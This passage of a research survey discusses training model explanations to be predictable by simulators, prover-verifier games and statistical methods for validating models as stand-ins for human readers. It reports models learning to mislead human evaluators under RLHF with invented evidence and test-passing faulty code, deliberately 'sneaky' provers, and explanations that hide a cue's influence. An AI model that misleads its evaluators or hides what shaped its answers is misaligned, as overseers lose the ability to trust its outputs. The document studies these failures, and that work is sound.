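With planted cues, the simulator's task amounts to detecting whether the cue changed the answer. The test cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to only 16% of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A simulator that always predicted "no change" would be right 84% of the time without detecting anything. Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean of two rates, or G-mean:

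G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of changed answers that the simulator detects. Specificity is the share of unchanged answers that it correctly identifies as unchanged. A simulator that always predicts "no change" has a recall of 0 and therefore a G-mean of 0.

On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, training raised recall from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. With specificity at 97%, G-mean would rise from 34% (√(0.12 × 0.97)) to 92% (√(0.87 × 0.97)). This 58-point increase is larger than any that Hase and Potts report for their four main datasets (31 to 48 points), so the figures may come from different runs or averages. On MMLU, G-mean rose by 35 points.

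The simulator's score without the chain of thought stayed about the same in these tests, so the improvement came from the explanations. A smaller model trained on MMLU also improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets, including medical exam questions. Describing the test in the prompt raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

Training barely helped with cues that count against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favour an answer but only from 53% to 57% on those that oppose one. The model had trained on the same four opposing cues and learned its training examples perfectly, but this did not carry over to new questions. A reader who has seen the model's explanations acknowledge the influence of cues may wrongly assume that no cue affected an answer when the explanation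 doesn't mention one.

The simulator's accuracy on general counterfactuals rose by only about 2 points. The simulation gain grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 on a set of questions about justice. These increases amount to 18 and 30 more correct predictions in 2,000. Accuracy fell slightly on MMLU.

One reason may be that the model has to write its explanation without information about what the next question will change. Hase and Potts tested this by moving the cue from the original question to the counterfactual. The model then had to guess which cue to discuss and explain in advance how it would respond to it. General counterfactuals present the same difficulty because they can change a question in many ways.

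### Could people use the trained explanations?

Hase and Potts do not describe any test with human readers. They compared different simulators, but each one apparently scored the same model it had helped train. It is therefore also unclear how well the explanations work for a simulator that was not used in training.

People would probably still benefit where the model admits to following a cue, because the admission is in plain English and the chains of thought are short. They averaged 133 words after training, about the same as before. If people's recall rose nearly as much as the simulator's did on SNLI, a study with a few dozen influenced answers would be enough to detect it.

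But much of this clarity comes from the researchers' rewriting instructions rather than the simulator's score. They told the rewriter to begin by strongly supporting the answer the model gives without the cue, then to state explicitly that it is changing its answer because of the cue. The simulator only checked that the result worked. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning without rewriting, the chains of thought grew from 137 to 187 words, and the G-mean on unfamiliar cues reached about 67%, compared with 81% with rewriting. Training on the score alone also leaves more room for wording that helps the simulator but means nothing to people.

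People might also gain less because they already suspect that the cue influenced the answer. In one physics example, the question is how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment marks "four times as much" as correct, and the model chooses it. Someone who knows that the pull would only double may guess, even without an explanation, that the comment misled the model. Simulators seldom guessed this from the question and answer alone, so an explanation admitting the comment's influence told them more than it might tell such a person.

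The explanations trained on general counterfactuals are harder to judge. In one SNLI pair, a man with a backpack looks at white objects on the ground, and the model says it doesn't follow that he is hiking. Before training, it explained that he might be on a street. The counterfactual puts him on a mountain trail, so the simulator wrongly predicted that the model would change its answer. After training, it explained that he "could be standing", which would still apply on the trail, and the simulator predicted correctly. A person could follow this explanation too. But Hase and Potts chose counterfactuals on which the simulator did not expect the model's answers, and people may find other answers unexpected.

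A higher score from one simulator also does not guarantee that explanations help people, since the explanations Karvonen and colleagues obtained by training helped weak simulators but misled strong ones. Before training, the explanations had helped neither group.

### When the answers change instead of the explanations

A model can also become easier to predict by changing its answers. On two of Hase and Potts's datasets, one on everyday moral judgments and one on law, training with general counterfactuals improved the simulator's predictions even when the simulator did not see the chain of thought. The model had become more consistent, and the explanations contributed little or nothing to the improvement.

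People might find such a model easier to predict too, without reading any of its explanations. That is useful, but the model's answers can get worse as a result. *Self-CTRL* gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". An explanation that states this rule would make the model very easy to predict, but the rule is poor because it blocks harmless requests and allows dangerous ones that avoid the word.

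Hase and Potts found a related side effect when they changed their reward to give more weight to examples where the explanation improves the simulator's prediction. These are usually examples where the model has followed a cue, because otherwise the simulator tends to be right already. The extra weight therefore teaches the model to admit to following cues, but also to follow them more often. A weight of 5 kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models, and higher weights could increase it.

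### Solutions that a small model can check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the effects of training a model to write for a model reader carry over to human readers. The researchers used grade-school maths problems and two language models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. The prover alternates between a "helpful" role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, in which it is rewarded for convincing but wrong ones. In each new round, the researchers train the verifier on solutions that include the prover's latest sneaky ones, which makes it harder to fool.

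In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. Excluding the four who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgments.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also describes a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did with less optimised ones. With the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds than in earlier ones. By the end, the prover had improved at maths, but people judged its solutions only about as accurately as they had judged the model's solutions before any of this training.

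Kirchner and colleagues' prover was less accurate than the one trained only on correctness, at 60% compared with 80%, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy half as much as training only on correctness did, which would put the starting accuracy at about 40%.

The benefit to people also depended on the verifier's size. Training gave similar results with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, the prover wrote nonsense. Asked for the age of a girl's father, it wrote at length about "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were often correct but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that poorly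 chosen training settings could explain both failures.

A smaller pilot study suggests that rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier is not enough to improve people's accuracy. When the prover's reward was the verifier's score, with no separate reward for being correct, people's accuracy did not change significantly over the rounds. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so tricks that fooled the small model may have fooled people as well. But the pilot had only ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

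Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by separating solving from explaining. One model learns to solve the problems, and another translates its solutions into a form that a small verifier can check. With small open models, the system answered 56.9% of test problems correctly, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%), while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. The translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did no experiments with people.

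### Answers that win approval

Training a model can also make people worse at judging its output. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to earn high ratings, usually from an automatic stand-in for human raters. In their tests, people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage and ten minutes to judge each solution to a programming problem.

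For programming, the stand-in approved any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Chen and colleagues gave similar evidence for using GPT-4 as a simulator.

The passage questions used two other stand-ins, one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies and the other on judgments of similar answers. In all three settings, people approved more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely rose:

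| Setting | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The trained model's arguments on these questions were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that people wrote for them.

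Ordinary training probably does not have effects this large. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that they believe made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In an online version of the critique, they still accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and note that this has happened in deployed systems. If they are right about the bugs, the human results are better evidence of what a badly flawed reward can do than of what standard training usually does.

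### Checking an answer and predicting the next one

In both experiments, people judged whether an answer was correct, whereas a simulator must predict how the model will answer another question. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution, which lets a reader verify the answer, from an explanation of how the model reached it. A reader could check a clear solution to one maths problem and still be unable to predict which problem the model will get wrong next.

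This difference matters especially for Kim and Lee's translator. They call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, even if the reasoning is new. New reasoning is harmless to a reader who only wants to check the answer, but it could leave out information a reader needs to predict the model's behavior. For example, if the solver had followed a professor's hint, a tidy proof of the same answer would hide the hint's influence.

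Counterfactual simulation training partly protects against the failure that Wen and colleagues describe, because its reward depends on the explained model's actual answers. A convincing explanation fails if it leads the simulator to a wrong prediction. Wen and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on true correctness misled people much less often. But counterfactual simulation training scores only the simulator's predictions, so an explanation that people misread would still pass if the simulator interpreted it correctly.

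Unlike Kirchner and colleagues' game, the training also has no sneaky opponent to expose the simulator's weaknesses, and the simulator doesn't learn from one round to the next. The simulator is also a large model. In the main experiments, Qwen3-235B predicted the answers of gpt-oss-120b, which has about half as many parameters. A large simulator can fill in missing steps that many people could not, whereas a small one may force the explained model to spell out its reasoning.

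## How can a study check that a model may stand in for people?

Researchers can check a model simulator by having people judge a random sample of the same counterfactuals. About a hundred can be enough to test whether the model agrees with people as well as another person would. Estimating people's simulation accuracy to within a few points takes several hundred human judgments, and estimating the gain takes more. Researchers can use the same judgments to correct the model's average when it is too high or too low, although this saves less human work than one might hope.

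### Decide what has to match

The first step is to decide what the simulator is for, because it can be good enough for one purpose but not another. Suppose people predict 69% of answers correctly without explanations and 77% with them, while the model scores 77% and 85%. The model overstates people's accuracy by 8 points but correctly estimates the gain from explanations. Its individual predictions need to match people's only if researchers will use them one at a time, for example to find explanations that would mislead a reader.

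If a study will use the simulator to rank explanation methods, people have to test some of those methods too. Detecting a ten-point difference takes about 300 human predictions per method, a quarter of the number needed to detect the five-point drop in the paraphrase test.

Before they see the human results, researchers should also decide how large an error they will accept. If they try several simulators or prompts and keep the one that agrees best with people, some of that agreement will be luck, so the final check needs new human judgments.

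### Give people and models the same test

People and the model need the same instructions and the same rule about abstaining. Otherwise a difference between them may come from the rules, as in Hong and Roth's StrategyQA study, where only the models could decline to guess. A simple solution is to require both to guess and to mark separately whether the explanation gave enough information.

A study can measure how much explanations help people only if it also tests people without explanations. A model can predict the same answer twice from separate prompts, but a person remembers the first attempt, so randomly assigning people to see each item with or without its explanation is safer.

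The human sample should cover many explanations. If people judge ten counterfactuals for each of 20 explanations, and their errors on the same explanation have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 judgments give only about as much precision as 105 independent ones. Judging one counterfactual for each of 200 explanations would avoid this loss.

### Make it hard to score well without the explanation

Poché and colleagues end their study of classifiers with five recommendations, which follow from their finding that simulators can score well by doing the task themselves.

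They recommend including more of the explained model's errors in the test than would occur naturally. Suppose a simulator predicts 90% of the explained model's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the explained model is wrong on 10% of questions, the simulator scores 86%, which looks respectable. If errors make up half of the test, it scores 70%, and the weakness is easier to see. But users will see the natural mixture, so estimating their accuracy requires weighting the results for correct and wrong answers back to their usual shares.

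They also recommend a label-leakage baseline, such as classes-as-concepts, which a real explanation should beat. For written explanations, the baseline could be the conclusion without the reasons.

Researchers should use several simulators and report each one separately, since an average can hide the fact that explanations made one simulator's predictions worse. Poché and colleagues advise favouring better models, which makes sense for testing whether an explanation contains useful information. But the best stand-in for people is the simulator whose predictions are most like theirs, and this may not be the strongest model.

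The other two recommendations are to report effect sizes from enough repeated runs and to choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from prior knowledge. A study can check whether people can also solve the tasks from prior knowledge by measuring their accuracy without explanations.

These precautions make a high score more meaningful, but they come from experiments without human readers. A study could take all of them and still use a simulator that predicts differently from people.

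### Compare the model with one person at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of its own members does. It has six steps:

1. At least three people and the model answer the same randomly chosen items.
2. The researchers set one person aside, say Ann. For each item, they calculate what share of the other people gave the same answer as the model, and what share gave the same answer as Ann.
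3. They count how often the model's score is at least as high as Ann's, and how often Ann's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. They test whether the model's share is significantly larger than Ann's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model.
5. They repeat this for every person and apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false wins to 5%.
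6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The test statistic in step 4 is:

t = (*d* − ε) ÷ (*s* ÷ √*n*)

Here *d* is Ann's share minus the model's, *n* is the number of items, and *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose Ann is a crowd worker who judges 100 counterfactuals. She and the model tie on 70, the model scores higher on 18 and Ann on 12. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 88% and Ann's is 82%, which makes *d* −0.06 and *s* 0.547. Then t = (−0.06 − 0.10) ÷ 0.0547, or about −2.9. The p-value is about 0.002, below the strictest threshold for three annotators (0.009), so the model wins against Ann.

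The allowance ε strongly affects the result. If Ann were an expert and ε were 0.2, the model would win even if she scored higher on 18 items and the model on only 12. Researchers must therefore report ε and how well the annotators agreed with each other, because weak annotators are easier to beat.

Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items are usually enough, although an ε of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150. The t-test requires at least 30 items.

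A model that always predicts "no change" might pass the test if the explained model rarely changes its answer and people expect this. Something similar happened when people rated whether summaries were factually consistent. They gave the top score 89% of the time, and the only model that passed also gave the top score most of the time. To address this, Calderon and colleagues give more weight to items whose majority answer is rare.

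Passing the test does not show that the model's accuracy matches a person's. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority answer gets the best possible score. If three people are each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions and make independent errors, their majority answer is right 78% of the time. A model that always gave that answer would be more accurate than any of the three, and would overstate a single reader's accuracy by 8 points.

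### When different people judge different items

The test requires enough answers from each person, but crowd workers often judge only a few items each. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapt it to this situation. They repeatedly draw a random sample of items with three human answers each, then replace one of the three with the model's answer. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, this lowers agreement by less than:

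allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If agreement among people is 0.5, it may fall to 0.45. The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of annotators. About 100 items were often enough in this test too.

Passing the test is weak evidence when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement, measured by alpha, was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. In the 2023 study of GPT-4, the human kappa of 0.265 on the preference task would be only just high enough, if kappa is a rough guide to alpha.

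Neither version can detect errors that the model shares with people. This is a drawback when the aim is to find the correct label, but not when the model stands in for human readers, because it is then supposed to make the same mistakes they do.

### Correct the model's average with human answers

A simulator that fails these tests can still help to estimate people's average accuracy. The method is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The model judges a large set of items, and both people and the model judge a smaller one. The smaller set shows how far the model's average is from people's, and the researchers subtract that difference:

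corrected accuracy = model's accuracy on the large set − (model's accuracy − people's accuracy on the shared set)

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model simulator is right on 85% of 2,000 counterfactuals. On 200 others, which one person each also judges, the model is right on 86% and people on 78%. The corrected estimate of people's accuracy is:

0.85 − (0.86 − 0.78) = 0.77

People scored 0.78 on the shared items, but those items seem to have been slightly easier than average, since the model scored one point higher on them than on the large set. The correction lowers the estimate to account for this.

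The uncertainty has two parts, one for each set:

variance = *V*(model − person) ÷ *n* + *V*(model) ÷ *N*

*n* is the number of shared items, 200, and *N* is the number in the large set, 2,000. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so *V*(model), the variance of the model's scores, is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. *V*(model − person) is the variance of the difference between the model's and the person's scores on the same item. It can't be calculated from the averages alone, because it depends on how often one is right and the other is wrong.

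Suppose only the model is right on 24 of the 200 shared items, and only the person on 8. The difference is then 1 on 12% of items, −1 on 4% and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.08 and its variance is 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.1536. The 95% interval is:

0.77 ± 1.96 × √(0.1536 ÷ 200 + 0.1275 ÷ 2,000) = 0.77 ± 0.057

People's accuracy is therefore probably between 71% and 83%. The model's uncorrected figure of 85% is outside this range, and its 95% interval of about ±1.6 points would have made that wrong figure look very precise.

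This method does not require the model to be accurate or its errors to be random. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared it with an earlier method and found that the newer method's intervals contained the true value as often as they should. But the basic version requires both sets of items to be random samples from the same population. If people judge only short explanations, or if only one set contains extra errors by the explained model, the correction may be wrong. The researchers must also choose the simulator and prompt without using these human answers.

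Simulation gain can be corrected in the same way, by correcting the accuracy with and without explanations separately and subtracting one from the other.

### When the correction saves human labour

In the example, the 200 human judgments alone would give 0.78 ± 0.057, an interval of practically the same width as the corrected one. Adding the 2,000 model judgments improves precision about as much as adding six more human judgments would.

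How much the correction saves depends on whether the model and people succeed on the same items. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, point out that the basic method can do worse than human answers alone when the model is a poor guide to them. They add a weight, λ, that controls how much the model counts:

estimate = people's accuracy + λ × (model's accuracy on the large set − model's accuracy on the shared set)

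With λ at 0, the estimate is the human average alone, and with λ at 1, it is the basic correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best weight for scores of 0 and 1, which is equivalent to:

λ = covariance of the model's and people's scores ÷ [(1 + *n* ÷ *N*) × *V*(model)]

Substituting this into their variance formula gives:

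variance = *V*(person) ÷ *n* × (1 − *r*² × *N* ÷ (*N* + *n*))

*V*(person) is the variance of people's scores, and *r* is the correlation between the model being right and the person being right. The table shows three ways in which the same averages, 86% for the model and 78% for people, could arise on the 200 shared items:

| Only model right | Only person right | Basic interval | Worth in human judgments | Weighted interval | Worth in human judgments |
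|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | ±4.1 points | 397 | ±4.0 points | 421 |
| 24 | 8 | ±5.7 points | 206 | ±5.1 points | 253 |
| 38 | 22 | ±7.7 points | 112 | ±5.7 points | 200 |

In the first row, the model is right whenever the person is, and the correction roughly doubles the value of the human judgments. In the last row, the model's errors are unrelated to the person's. The basic correction then loses nearly half the value of the human judgments, while the weighted version sets λ to about zero, so the model's judgments have almost no effect. The basic correction neither helps nor hurts when the model or the person, but not both, is right on about 16.5% of items.

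Even with unlimited model judgments, the share of human work saved can't exceed *r*². To halve the number of human judgments, *r* must be at least 0.71, which may be hard to reach because single human predictions are noisy. In Hong and Roth's StrategyQA study, the weaker simulator's errors seemed almost independent of people's errors, so *r* was probably near zero and the correction would have saved very little human work.

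Measuring a gain takes more human judgments because both accuracies are uncertain. If both conditions resemble the middle row and use different items, estimating the gain to within 3 points takes about 1,470 human judgments per condition without the weighted correction and 1,160 with it. At 60 cents per human judgment, the correction would reduce the total cost of human judgments for both conditions from about $1,760 to $1,390, but it would also require about 11,600 model judgments per condition.

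Researchers who already have human labels for every item can test the correction before relying on it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does this with five existing datasets, revealing a random 5% to 40% of the human labels.

### Why the check has to be repeated

A simulator that passes on one task may fail on another, even when the tasks seem similar. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments with images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for features involving colour but did poorly on features involving shape, such as an irregular border. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets and found that whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt. Every model passed the test on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed it on a dataset about persuasion. In counterfactual simulation, passing a check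 on yes/no trivia is therefore weak evidence that a model can stand in for people on medical advice.

The simulator's errors can also change with the model being explained. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well a judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones using Youden's J, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Applying the same correction for the judge's errors to both models could reverse their ranking and give a misleadingly narrow interval.

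The same could happen with explanations. Suppose a simulator estimates that people predict model A with 85% accuracy, which is 8 points too high, and model B with 82% accuracy, which is 2 points too high. People's actual accuracy is 77% for A and 80% for B, so they predict B better. If the researchers subtract 8 points from both estimates, they get 77% and 74% and wrongly conclude that people predict A better. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model before deciding whether the models can share a correction.

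Some corrections are meant to be reused. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses one based on how often the judge model correctly labels right and wrong answers, and argues that it can remain valid when the test items change. But this holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they did not for the biology questions.

A model that matches readers overall may not match every group of readers. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed Omar and colleagues' test when all annotators were pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed with Latinx annotators. In a test of explanations, the important groups might be doctors and patients, or people with and without experience of language models. A simulator that matches trained annotators may not match any of these groups. If the explanations are meant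 for several groups, the study needs to check the simulator against each one.

A study that replaces its simulator also needs a new check, even if the replacement is a newer version of the same model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on fixed sets of responses. Among Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, only the step from the smallest to the next size brought a robust improvement, and successive MiniMax releases brought none.

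This check takes the least work to repeat. The human answers stay valid as long as the explanations, counterfactuals and explained model are unchanged, so researchers can run the new simulator on the stored items and recalculate everything. They should keep those items private, because a later model could learn the answers in training. If the explained model changes, or if training has changed how it writes its explanations, people have to judge new items. If people and the simulator then differ, the paraphrase test can help show whether the simulator relies on wording that people cannot use.
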